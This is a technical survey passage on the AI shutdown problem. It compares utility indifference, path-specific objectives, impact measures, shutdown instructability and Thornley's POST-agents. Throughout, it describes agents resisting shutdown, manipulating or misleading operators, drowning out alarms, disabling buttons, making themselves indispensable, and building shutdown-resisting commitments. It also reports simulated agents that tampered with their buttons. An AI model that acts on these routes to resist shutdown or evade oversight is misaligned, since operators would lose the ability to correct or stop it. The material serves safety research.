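The agent still has no incentive to influence the button, but it now dissuades the operator, because a contented operator won't unplug it.

Telling people not to use other means if the button fails would remove this incentive, but Taylor considers that brittle and unrealistic. Path-specific objectives are a better solution. The designer can set the button to the value it would have had if the agent had left this particular operator alone, rather than setting it independently of the operator. The button is then pressed for operators who would have pressed it and unpressed for the rest, who have no reason to pull the plug. In the example, leaving the operator alone scores 6, dissuading them scores 5 and provoking them scores 1.5.

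The same change also prevents the bad bet, because an operator who is reaching for the button now counts as one who will press it. But the designer needs a causal model of what each operator would have done, which is much harder to obtain than a pair of forced settings.

### Weights that depend on the agent's policy

Another way to choose the weights is to use the real probability of a press under the agent's own policy. This is the rule from *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, in which the agent's distribution over actions also serves as the default. If the agent's current distribution is d, the score of an alternative d′ is

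$$v_d(d') = \sum_b P(B=b \mid d)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',\, do(B=b)].$$

The distribution d is optimal if no alternative d′ scores higher than d. Changing d′ doesn't change the weights, so the agent sees no benefit in influencing the button. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one optimal distribution exists, though it may involve randomising.

In the running example, leaving the operator alone scores 1 more than dissuading them and 0.5 more than provoking them, whatever the weights. Leaving them alone is therefore a solution without any randomising, and the weights match the real 50% chance of a press.

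The earlier paperclip game has no such solution, so its agent had to randomise between shutting down immediately and making ten paperclips.

In a ten-step version, the agent's score can be far higher than its actual expected utility. A person presses the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. The agent earns 1 per paperclip if the button is not pressed, and 1 for each step it spends shut down if it is. In one solution, the agent shuts down at once with probability 4/9 and otherwise makes paperclips until it sees a press. Its score is about 5.6, but its actual expected utility is about 1.1. It could have got 9 by destroying the button. Some loss is intended, since the agent is supposed to give up whatever it could gain by controlling the button, but a designer would probably prefer an agent that made seven paperclips and stopped.

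In the earlier coin example, the agent does worse by ignoring warnings of a press. Suppose that heads leads to a press, that a paperclip is worth 3 if a press follows, and that a staple is worth 2 if none does. Making a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails would yield 2.5 on average. But because the rule draws the button's value separately from the coin, this plan scores only 1.25 under the rule, while making paperclips every time scores 1.5. The agent therefore makes paperclips every time and averages 1.5.

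*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes a variant that calculates the weights from a preset distribution over actions and the evidence so far. An agent that saw heads could then expect the button to be pressed. One comment on the post points out that the preset distribution may differ greatly from the agent's real behaviour. For example, if random actions never lead to a press, an agent with random actions as its default will ignore the button. Another comment warns that the agent may want to rewrite itself to make its current weights permanent, because it doesn't expect to agree with the weights it will use later. A trusted default policy resolves the first problem but not the second.

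### Preserving the utility function

An agent that can rewrite itself might remove the compensation along with the shutdown behaviour. Armstrong thought that an indifferent agent would normally replace its utility function only with another indifferent one, but warned that this isn't guaranteed because, for instance, another agent might threaten to blow up any AI with an indifferent utility function.

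Holtman models the agent's reward function as a part of the world that the agent's actions can change. The agent uses its current reward function to evaluate the future, including what a successor with a different reward function would do. Holtman also changes the compensation. At the moment of a press, it equals the value of continuing the task from the current state minus the value that an agent pursuing $R^S$ could obtain from that state. This avoids conditioning on whether a press occurs. The agent then didn't lobby at any level of lobbying power Holtman tried.

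Suppose that continuing with the task is worth 10 and proper shutdown is worth 2. After a press, the agent expects 2 + 10 − 2 = 10. If it had altered its shutdown goal so that its successor earned nothing by the original standard, it would expect 0 + 10 − 2 = 8, so it has a reason to keep the shutdown goal as long as a press is possible. But if it let the machinery needed for shutdown break, the value deducted would fall too, and it would still expect 0 + 10 − 0 = 10. Holtman therefore needs the separate penalty for neglected machinery.

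While working on the proof, Holtman discovered a loophole that he calls virtual self-sabotage. The agent could build a device that inspects its computer and wrecks production only if it finds $R^S$ installed as the whole reward function. The device never goes off in reality, because the real agent has the combined function installed, but it does go off in the hypothetical case used to calculate the deduction, which falls from 2 to 0. The agent then expects 2 + 10 − 0 = 12 after a press, and in simulation it lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman closes the loophole by calculating the deduction for an agent that pursues $R^S$ but has the same combined function installed, so that no device can distinguish the two agents.

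Holtman proves that the repaired agent pursues the task reward, including its penalty for neglected machinery, before a button press and the shutdown reward afterward. The proof assumes that the agent can always preserve its reward function and chooses to do so. This assumption fails if the agent is offered a large enough bribe. In one simulation, the agent gave up its compensation in return for six extra petrol cars. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the number of cars required to about 5,000. But a very large penalty might lead an agent to devote extensive resources to protection against giant meteorites, or to give in to threats that aren't very credible.

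The proof also doesn't establish that the agent leaves the button alone. In Holtman's simulations, the agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so let it make 1% more cars in a step, and did neither when doing so reduced output by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to tamper with. For example, the agent's software could treat the button as pressed whenever signed messages from a remote operations centre stop arriving. To disable the button, the agent would then have to break the encryption or steal the centre's key.

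## Influence on the button without an incentive to influence it

Holtman's simulated agent gains nothing from a change in its button's state, yet it disables the button when doing so happens to yield 1% more cars. Two claims about an agent and its off switch are easy to confuse:

- The agent gains nothing by way of the button.
- The agent's choice doesn't change the chance of a press.

An agent with no control incentive on the button may still influence it. An action can increase the agent's expected utility for an unrelated reason and change the button as a side effect, which the definition does not rule out.

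### A noisy way of working

Suppose the agent in the running example can also choose to work noisily at D1. The noisy method is faster, so carrying on with the button unpressed yields 11 instead of 10. The noise also happens to drown out the alarm that alerts the operator when something is wrong. Only the most worried operator, with ε = 1, still presses the button, so the chance of a press falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Stopping after a press still yields 2.

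A path-specific agent whose default action is to leave the operator alone plans as though the chance of a press were still 0.5. It scores the noisy method at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 11 = 6.5, compared with 6 for leaving the operator alone and working quietly, and so it adopts the noisy method. The other objectives lead to the same choice:

| Objective | Score for working quietly | Score for working noisily | Actual chance of a press after the choice |
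|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | 6 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 11 | 0.1 |
| Causal indifference (average of the two cases) | 6 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Path-specific | 6 | 6.5 | 0.1 |

Working noisily has the same effect on the operator as dissuading them, but dissuading has a path-specific score of only 5. The noisy method scores higher because it raises utility through a path other than its effect on the operator. The score does not depend on how much the method interferes with the button, so the agent would also choose a noisy method that yielded 10.01, or one that silenced the alarm for every operator.

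Removing the incentive still helps in some cases. If the noise slowed the work down, so that carrying on yielded a utility of only 9, an agent maximising ordinary utility would choose the noisy method anyway, for an expected utility of 8.3. The path-specific agent would score that method at 5.5 and work quietly instead. It also has no reason to make more noise than the work requires. But it has no reason to reduce the noise either, and would reject a muffler that lowered its score by 0.1.

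### Manipulation for a bonus

Carey and Everitt give an example in which both utility indifference and causal indifference fail because of a side effect of this kind. An operator is equally likely to want the agent to stop or to carry on. If the agent leaves the operator alone, the operator presses the button exactly when they want the agent to stop. If the agent manipulates the operator at D1, the operator may not press the button even when they want the agent to stop.

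The task reward $R^N$ is 1 for carrying on, plus a positive bonus γ for manipulating the operator. The bonus can be any size and comes directly from the manipulation, not from the operator's response. The shutdown reward $R^S$ penalises carrying on.

Under utility indifference, the agent picks the first move that is best for the task given no press. Manipulating is worth 1 + γ and leaving the operator alone is worth 1, so the agent manipulates. Under causal indifference, the agent also manipulates, because doing so adds γ when an intervention holds the button unpressed and subtracts nothing in the other case. A path-specific agent with *leave* as its default would manipulate too, since the bonus counts whenever the button is unpressed under that default. All three agents then obey the button at D2.

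Carey and Everitt put the human's utility at −4 when the agent carries on against the operator's wishes, and at −1/4 on average. One set of assumptions that fits both figures is that a coin toss decides whether a manipulated operator presses the button, and that carrying on is worth 3 to an operator who wants it:

| The operator wants the agent to | Coin toss leads to | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|
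| carry on | no press | 3 |
| carry on | a press | 0 |
| stop | no press | −4 |
| stop | a press | 0 |

Each row has a probability of 1/4, so the human's average is (3 − 4)/4 = −1/4. An agent that was always off would give the human 0, so this obedient and indifferent agent is worse for the human than no agent. Under the same assumptions, an agent that left the operator alone and obeyed would give the human 1.5.

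The example doesn't contradict the two propositions about indifference, because both assume that the operator remains vigilant. In the example, some operators who want the agent to stop no longer press the button.

Carey and Everitt call the agent's first move manipulation. But these agents count as non-manipulative if that means having no control incentive on the button, because misleading the operator isn't what earns them the bonus. The agents may be merely careless, as people who count only intentional influence as manipulation would say, but they still mislead the operator.

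### The stability condition

In *Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives*, Farquhar and colleagues prove that their objective removes the control incentive, but warn that the resulting policy may still systematically affect the delicate variable as a side effect. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to affect it badly.

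Their example of something both manipulable and stable is a puzzle box. Someone who presses the right spots can take it apart easily, but it stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They also compare this to computer security. If a program makes users type out a phrase before it deletes their files, few people will delete anything by accident, but the phrase does nothing to stop an attacker. A secret password would protect against both accidents and attacks. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are protected against accidents but not against attacks.

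An agent with no incentive to interfere with an off switch's hardware is unlikely to damage it, for example by cutting a cable. But the agent's ordinary work still affects the operator's decision to press the switch, because it changes the alarms, logs, workload and trust in the agent that the decision depends on.

A single natural behaviour with bad results shows that a system is unstable, and the noisy method is such a behaviour. Stability is harder to establish. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as contingent, empirical and a matter of degree, because a manipulable variable is by definition one that some actions can harm, and an agent might take those actions for another reason. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that implements a reward function, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political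 preferences. An operator who spends all day watching one agent fits neither description well.

Side effects matter most when the actions that cause them also score highly. Suppose the agent can choose among four working methods at two sites. At the first site, faster methods are noisier and drown out the alarm. At the second, faster methods look more dangerous to the operator.

| Payoff for carrying on unpressed | Path-specific score | Chance of a press at the first site | Chance of a press at the second site |
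|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10.5 | 6.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 11 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 11.5 | 6.75 | 0 | 1 |

The path-specific agent takes the fastest method at both sites. With that method, nobody ever presses the button at the first site and everybody does at the second. An agent trying to prevent presses would make the same choice at the first site, as would an agent trying to cause them at the second. The path-specific agent is trying to do neither, but a better optimiser with more methods to choose from would still shift the probability of a press further in whichever direction the faster methods happen to shift it.

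Farquhar and colleagues connect this with a point from *Counterfactual control incentives*. If a delicate variable has *mutual information* with the utility, meaning that knowing one tells you something about the other, an agent may influence the variable systematically without an incentive to do so. In their example, the posts that a recommender's user would find most interesting, given the user's present outlook, would also radicalise the user. A recommender that predicts clicks from the user's original opinions would still choose these posts, because they score best on those opinions too.

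*Counterfactual control incentives* gives an example from mobile games. A matching algorithm pairs a new player with a more skilled opponent who is carrying an expensive item. The new player loses, concludes that the item is the key to winning, and buys it. A designer could score the algorithm on what the player would have bought with their original beliefs. But if the same pairing also raised that score, the algorithm would still make it, and the player's beliefs would still change.

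A control incentive on some other variable can have the same result. Suppose the operator rates the agent's manner every hour and the ratings count towards the agent's utility. The agent then has a control incentive on the operator's mood, and the operator presses the button less often when in a good mood. Carey and colleagues had this situation in mind when they warned about proxies. If the designer has marked only the button as delicate, the path-specific score still includes all the utility the agent gains by keeping the operator cheerful.

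### Drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on an unstable system, a content-recommendation simulation that Krueger and colleagues built. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws users, and more loyal types appear more often. A small neural network picks an article for each user. The user clicks with a probability that depends on their interest in that type of article, and the network receives a reward of 1 for a click.

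Each recommendation also makes users who click more loyal and makes all users slightly more interested in whatever they were shown. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate because they thought a recommender may win loyal users through good service but shouldn't try to change their tastes.

The networks learn in two ways. Each adjusts itself gradually to predict clicks, and every ten steps the best-performing networks replace the worst. The second process rewards networks that have made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues therefore made the score that it uses path-specific, and tried all three ways of setting the default course:

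- The fixed state kept every user's interests as they were at the start.
- The policy baseline simulated how interests would have changed if the articles had been chosen at random.
- The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite type of article became slightly more of a favourite at every step.

They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps each, and measured how far the users' interests moved from their starting point. All three versions slowed the drift by a similar amount compared with the ordinary score, though the policy baseline slowed it marginally more than the other two. The recommendations remained about as accurate, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves the networks between environments, produced less drift at first but more by the end, because it eventually made the recommendations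 more accurate.

None of the methods stopped users' interests from drifting. Interests changed even when a random policy, which has no incentives, chose the articles. They changed faster when users saw the same topic repeatedly, which is what an accurate recommender shows them, so some of the drift results from accurate recommendations.

The simulation can't be used to estimate how strong such effects are in real people, because its designers wrote the rule that makes users like what they see. But it does separate two causes of drift that would be hard to separate in real data. Part of the drift disappeared when the incentive was removed, and the rest came from the recommendations themselves.

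An operator who watches an agent succeed at a hundred tasks will probably check the next one less carefully. A reliable agent could therefore make the operator less likely to press its off switch, even if its objective didn't reward gaining the operator's trust.

### Impact incentives

Carey, Langlois and colleagues later added a concept that covers side effects as well as instrumental control. As Carey defines it, an agent has an *impact incentive* on a variable X, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π satisfies

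$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(X^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\,X^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c.$$

Here δ measures the distance between two values of X, and c is a threshold the analyst chooses. The definition depends on whether behaving optimally changes X compared with the baseline, regardless of whether the change is useful to the agent.

For the button, let δ be 1 when the operator presses in one case but not in the other, and 0 otherwise. Let the baseline be to leave the operator alone. The noisy method changes the response of operators whose ε is from 2 to 5, so its distance from the baseline is 0.4. The path-specific agent's only optimal policy is to work noisily, so the agent has an impact incentive on the button for any threshold below 0.4.

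The graphical criterion is correspondingly broader. A single-decision diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. They can be on separate branches, whereas a control incentive needs a single path that runs through X to the utility. The proof has three short steps:

- If X isn't downstream of the decision, no policy changes it, and the distance is always 0.
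- If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal. The baseline is then optimal too, and its distance from itself is 0.
- If both are downstream, let the decision be 0 or 1, and copy its value along the paths to X and to the utility. Every optimal policy then chooses 1, so X is 1. Under a baseline that always chooses 0, X is 0.

A path-specific objective removes the path from the button to the score but leaves D1 connected to both, so the diagram still admits an impact incentive. A designer could rule one out from the graph alone only by making the button independent of everything the agent does or by making D1 irrelevant to the agent's score.

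The broader concept has the advantage of depending less on how the analyst draws the agent. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a system that uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst treats the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, the future state lies on a path from its decision to its utility, and the diagram admits a control incentive on that state. If the analyst treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the utility is the estimate itself, so the future state is off the path and any effect on it is a side effect. The physical system and any harm it does are the same in both cases, and the diagram admits an impact incentive on the future state in both.

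### Forbidding every effect on the button

Since an impact incentive covers both kinds of influence, a designer might try to eliminate it by penalising any departure from the baseline. Carey discusses such penalties, called *impact measures*. Suppose the designer reduces the path-specific score by λ times the distance from the baseline. The noisy method then scores 6.5 − 0.4λ, and the agent stops using it once λ exceeds 1.25.

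The penalty would also discourage behaviour that people want. Suppose that half of the agent's plans are harmful, regardless of the operator's mood, and that the operator can't tell which. If the agent says nothing, the operator presses the button when ε is at most 5. If the agent reports truthfully on its plan, the operator presses exactly when the plan is harmful. The report changes what the operator does in half of all cases:

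| Agent's behaviour | Distance from the baseline | Chance of a press |
|---|---|---|
| says nothing (the baseline) | 0 | 0.5 |
| works noisily | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| provokes the operator | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| reports truthfully | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| calms every worried operator and alarms every calm one | 1 | 0.5 |

By this measure, telling the operator the truth counts as more interference than drowning out the alarm. If the report brings the agent no other benefit, any positive λ makes it stay silent.

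A test that compared the overall chance of a press, instead of each operator's response, would allow the truthful report. Carey points out that this comparison is also easier to make in practice. An experimenter can measure how often people press under each policy, but can't observe what the same operator would have done under both. However, the test would also allow the behaviour in the last row, which reverses every operator's decision while leaving the chance of a press at 0.5.

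A penalty also brings back a control incentive, as Carey observes, because the real button now affects the agent's score. The agent has a reason to keep the button close to its baseline by any available means. Suppose the penalty is large and depends only on the overall chance of a press, and that the agent can provoke four of the calm operators at a loss of 0.1. If it works noisily and provokes those four, the chance of a press returns to 0.5 and the agent scores 6.4, compared with 6 for working quietly. The operators who can no longer hear the alarm still don't press, and the four it provoked press for no good reason.

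Carey suggests using a path-specific objective when designers worry about deliberate manipulation but accept other changes, such as users of a recommender discovering new interests. An impact measure is more suitable when designers know how the variable should behave and want to prevent any departure from that, whatever the cause. An off switch doesn't fit the case for an impact measure, because people want the operator to press it more often when the agent is working badly and less often when it is working well. Good work and honest reports ought to affect the button.

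A baseline in which the agent always reports truthfully would help, since silence would then be the departure from it. But the designer would have to specify what an honest and sufficient report contains, which is much of what the operator needed from the agent. Indifference doesn't make the agent report honestly. Carey and Everitt say that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes the same criticism of utility indifference.

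## Definitions based on behaviour and on preferences

An agent with no control incentive on its shutdown button can still make its operator less likely to press it, and the definition doesn't require the agent to obey. Carey and Everitt's definition instead concerns how a particular agent interacts with a particular human, regardless of the agent's reasons. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, requires that the agent's preferences never favour one time of shutdown over another. The three definitions rule out different agents, and checking them requires different knowledge.

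### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt measure success by the human's utility U, with 0 as a neutral level. A policy is *beneficial* if it gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Let $U_{\text{off}}$ be the utility the human would get if an intervention on S shut the agent down. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down if someone presses the button, so that $P(S=\text{off} \mid do(B=1)) = 1$. Because the press is an intervention, the condition also covers situations in which nobody would have pressed.
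- **Vigilance:** the human presses whenever $\mathbb{E}[U \mid pa_B] < \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}} \mid pa_B]$, where $pa_B$ is what the human knows when deciding whether to press. The human may also press at other times.
- **Caution:** $\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}] \geq 0$, so that shutting the agent down would not leave the human below the neutral level on average.

The expectations in the second condition use the agent's actual policy, not the human's beliefs about it. So a human who sees no reason to press the off switch because the agent has lied to them may not count as vigilant.

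Each condition rules out behaviour that the other two allow. In the earlier example of manipulation for a bonus, carrying on is equally likely to be worth 3 or −4 to the operator, and shutdown is worth 0 unless the agent changes that.

| Missing condition | What the agent does | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| none | leaves the operator alone and obeys | 1.5 |
| obedience | ignores every press | −0.5 |
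| vigilance | manipulates the operator, so that a coin toss decides whether they press | −0.25 |
| caution | makes itself indispensable, so that shutting it down is worth −5 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the agent would stop if anyone pressed the button. But even an operator who dislikes what the agent is doing loses less by letting it continue (−4) than by shutting it down (−5), so a vigilant operator never has to press the button.

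The proof that an instructable agent is beneficial splits the human's possible states of knowledge into two groups. In the first, the human would be better off with the agent shut down. A vigilant human then presses, an obedient agent stops, and the human gets exactly what shutdown gives them. In the second group, letting the agent continue is at least as good as shutting it down, since otherwise the state would belong to the first. Averaging over both groups gives

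$$\mathbb{E}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}] \geq 0,$$

where the second inequality is caution.

### When the human changes their mind

Carey and Everitt also define *shutdown alignment*, which, unlike instructability, doesn't require someone to supervise the agent constantly. An aligned agent shuts down whenever the human would be better off if it did, whether or not anyone presses the button. Combined with caution, alignment makes the agent beneficial by almost the same proof. Every instructable agent is aligned, and the two properties are nearly equivalent for a cautious agent that controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down every time, and remains uncertain about the human's values. Such an agent can be aligned only by keeping the human vigilant and obeying any press of the button.

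The difference between them appears when the human's values change. An agent is *non-obstructive* if, across a range of such changes, the human always does at least as well with the agent as they would if it shut down. Alexander Turner had suggested that non-obstruction is why people want corrigible systems. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of mind that preserves vigilance.

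For the first direction, a change of mind affects what the human values and when they press. Obedience still holds after the change because it concerns what follows a press, however the press came about, and vigilance still holds by assumption. By the argument in the previous proof, the human then does at least as well as under shutdown. For the converse, suppose the agent would ignore a press in some situation. Take a human who presses in that situation and for whom it is extremely bad if the agent carries on after a press. This human would do better if the agent shut down, so the agent is obstructive. A similar construction works for a lapse in vigilance.

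An aligned agent can be obstructive. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's instruction and then does the opposite of what the user says. It works out what the user wants and shuts down when it should, so it counts as aligned. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would leave them with a utility of −1, compared with 0 if it shut down.

The equivalence does not involve caution, so a non-obstructive agent may still make itself indispensable. It only has to do as well as shutdown would, even if it has made shutdown harmful.

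### The manipulation that instructability permits

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable agent may still influence the human's mood, preferences, or instructions about matters other than shutdown. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The manipulation has to come with enough benefit that a vigilant human would still let the agent continue. An agent might also manipulate the human into being vigilant, provided other good effects make up for the harm.

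Unlike the incentive definition, instructability also treats causing a press differently from preventing one. Vigilance sets a minimum on presses but no maximum, so an agent may provoke any number of needless presses as long as it remains cautious. If it provoked a press every time in the example above, it would still satisfy all three conditions, but the human would get 0 instead of 1.5.

According to Carey and Everitt, a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. The claim about withheld information needs qualifying, because vigilance depends on what the human knows. Suppose that shutdown is worth 0, that carrying on is worth 3 when the agent's plan is good and −2 when it is bad, that each is equally likely, and that the operator can tell which it is from an alarm. When the alarm works, the operator stops the bad plans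 and gets 1.5 on average. If the agent drowns out the alarm, the operator can't tell the plans apart, and carrying on is worth 0.5 on average. That is better than shutdown, so an operator who never presses the button counts as vigilant, and the agent is still shutdown instructable. If bad plans were worth −4, the average would be −0.5 and the operator would have to press every time. Under this definition, the human doesn't end up below the neutral level, but they can still lose much of what they would have gained by deciding with full information.

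### What it takes to check instructability

A behavioural definition is easier to test in that, as Carey and Everitt point out, the tester doesn't need to see inside the agent or assume that it maximises a utility function. Obedience suits this approach particularly well. When Biyani and colleagues insert a shutdown request into a recorded session, they in effect perform the intervention do(B = 1), and they can do so at points where no real user would have asked the agent to stop. They also give the agent a way to verify the request, since a refusal might otherwise mean only that the agent doubted the request's source.

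The same procedure can't test vigilance, because inserting the request bypasses the human's decision. A tester would have to observe real people deciding whether to press the off switch, and judge in each case whether they should have pressed it. The result would also apply only to those people, since instructability depends on the human as well as the agent. The same agent might be instructable with an expert operator but not with a novice.

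Judging caution, or whether someone ought to have pressed the off switch, requires knowing their true utility function. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If some policy meets all three constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable policy, because those constraints define shutdown instructability. But they concede that a designer who had the human's utility function could build an agent to maximise it directly, and would have little use for instructions. The off switch is supposed to help when the designer has the objective wrong, so a method that needs the correct objective as an input is not a satisfactory solution.

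They see the definition instead as a target for methods that need less knowledge. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, the agent could explain the consequences of its intended actions, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could help detect lies. Designers could promote caution by favouring actions with small or reversible effects. These methods would probably make the human vigilant more often, but the equivalence with non-obstruction requires vigilance with probability one.

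Obedience depends on what counts as shutdown, though not on the human's values. Pulling the plug is enough for a simple system, but it could be dangerous if the system is running an electricity network, and useless if the system has handed its work to other agents.

### Three theorems about preferences

Thornley argues that denying capable agents every means of resisting shutdown would be difficult and costly, and so asks which preferences would make an agent leave its shutdown button alone. Three theorems in Thornley's earlier paper show why ordinary preferences would not do this.

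They concern *trajectories*, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to trajectories. In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press, and a press shuts the agent down at once. The theorem assumes that the agent:

1. ranks two lotteries the same way whatever other options it has;
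2. thinks at least one step ahead, by predicting what it would do next;
3. doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button;
4. doesn't mind shifts of probability between lotteries to which it is indifferent;
5. has transitive preferences, so that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
6. prefers a higher chance of whichever lottery it prefers.

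The *First Theorem* states that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what follows a press. The third and fourth conditions make the agent indifferent to the attempt itself, so its options differ only in the chance of a press. The sixth implies that it picks the option that makes its preferred result most likely.

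An agent could avoid this conclusion by having no preference about the button. The *Second Theorem* shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are also *complete*, meaning that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. This is because an agent that is exactly indifferent between X and Y prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X.

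Thornley's example is an agent that discovers from 0 to 5 facts in a run, which can be short or long. This gives 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. The agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, so each short run can tie with at most one long run. If its preferences are complete, it lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs and has one in at least 30. A useful agent must have many preferences between runs of the same length, and completeness then gives it preferences about when to shut down.

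The *Third Theorem* drops the assumption that manipulation requires no sacrifice. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what other options are available, and that the agent cares only about how far it achieves its goals at each step and when it shuts down. An agent patient enough to give up some success now for more later will also, in some cases, give up success now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down now or after one more step in which it discovers nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts to avoid shutdown and discover the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and agents generally need patience to be useful.

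These results suggest looking for a condition that a useful agent could violate. An agent trained to dislike manipulating its button would violate the third condition of the First Theorem. Thornley doubts that such training would be reliable, because an agent punished for blocking the button might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers had tested, or might acquire an aversion too weak to deter it when manipulation offered an unusually large benefit. Thornley's later proposal gives up completeness instead.

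### Preferences that ignore the time of shutdown

Thornley proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown at the same time, and none between trajectories that end at different times. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

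People's preferences can have gaps like this. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No utility function can represent this pattern, because both versions of mint would need the same utility as pistachio, and therefore as each other. A large enough improvement to one option would make a person prefer it, but no improvement to a long trajectory makes a POST-agent prefer it to a short one.

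Designers train such an agent by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and preventing it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then does best by choosing lengths at random. A 2026 follow-up, *Towards shutdownable agents*, applies the proposal to language models as well as reinforcement learning agents.

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would not be safe. Thornley argues that a POST-agent won't do this, because a competent agent never assigns a probability of exactly zero to any possible time of shutdown. Allowing and resisting shutdown therefore lead to the same set of possible trajectory lengths with different probabilities, and the agent can have preferences between such lotteries.

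A further condition determines what those preferences are. If an agent lacks a preference between several outcomes, it won't pay to shift probability among them. Someone content to let a wheel choose their ice cream wouldn't bribe the shop to bias the spin. From these assumptions Thornley derives *Neutrality*: if one option is at least as good as another for every possible time of shutdown, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it. The following example concerns an agent that cares only about paperclips:

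| Option | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because allowing it yields one more paperclip at either length.

Neutrality doesn't rank options when one is better for short runs and the other is better for long ones. With further assumptions, Thornley obtains *Neutrality+*, under which the agent adds up an option's expected utility at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. The agent behaves as if it were certain that it can't affect when it shuts down, even if it knows that it can. Designers can use training to set how much weight the agent gives each length, so it can plan as though early shutdown were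 rare.

In the running example, the run is short if the button is pressed and long if it isn't. With equal weights on short and long runs, leaving the operator alone scores 2 + 10 = 12, dissuading them 1 + 9 = 10, provoking them 1.5 + 9.5 = 11 and saving work 5 + 9 = 14. These are twice the scores under causal indifference, so the agent makes the same choices. But the designer doesn't have to draw a diagram, mark the button as delicate or choose a default action. Training doesn't require a definition of manipulation either, because the reward depends only on the length of each run and how well the agent did for that length.

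### Objections to the proposal

Neutrality prevents resistance only if resisting hinders the agent's goals at least slightly. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because resisting takes time and energy that the agent could otherwise use to pursue those goals. The exceptions include accidents, such as an agent building its paperclip factory on top of the off button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley proposes installing several independent ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

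Adding extra buttons works for hardware but not for an operator's judgement. Neutrality requires the agent to use the noisy working method from the previous section, because that method does as well as working quietly if the button is pressed and better if it isn't. Extra buttons don't help if the noise keeps the operator from hearing the alarm.

Another objection is that neutral agents can be reckless. Thornley describes an agent that can earn money for its user by working or stealing:

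| Option | Money if shut down early | Money if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 0.01 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 0.99 |

Stealing earns the agent a dollar more whether it is shut down early or late, so it steals, even though people will almost certainly shut it down. Thornley replies that people can then retrain the agent to care about the law, because it won't resist. Retraining limits the damage only if people can recover from the first theft.

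The proposal also faces a version of the problem of managing the news. Suppose an agent has secured a total of 2, and a coin toss decides whether it can earn another 3 at the next step. If the toss goes badly, the agent completes that step and earns nothing. If it goes well, there is an 80% chance that people shut the agent down before it can collect. Among the runs that include the extra step, the average total is 2.5. If the agent builds a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only after a good toss, the average rises to 3.33, because a larger share of those runs follow a good toss. Shorter runs are worth 2 either way, so the neutral agent builds the robot.

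As with utility indifference, the problem arises because the method conditions on whether shutdown happens. Thornley replies that the agent must be able to commit itself before the toss, since it has no reason to resist afterwards, and that commitments use up resources. If the robot reduced the total by 1 at both lengths, the agent wouldn't build it. With equal weights, though, it would build it if the reduction were less than about 0.42. Any reduction deters resistance in ordinary cases, but here only a large enough one does. Thornley adds that an agent looking for the commitment that uses the fewest resources would probably not try to hide it, so people could notice and intervene.

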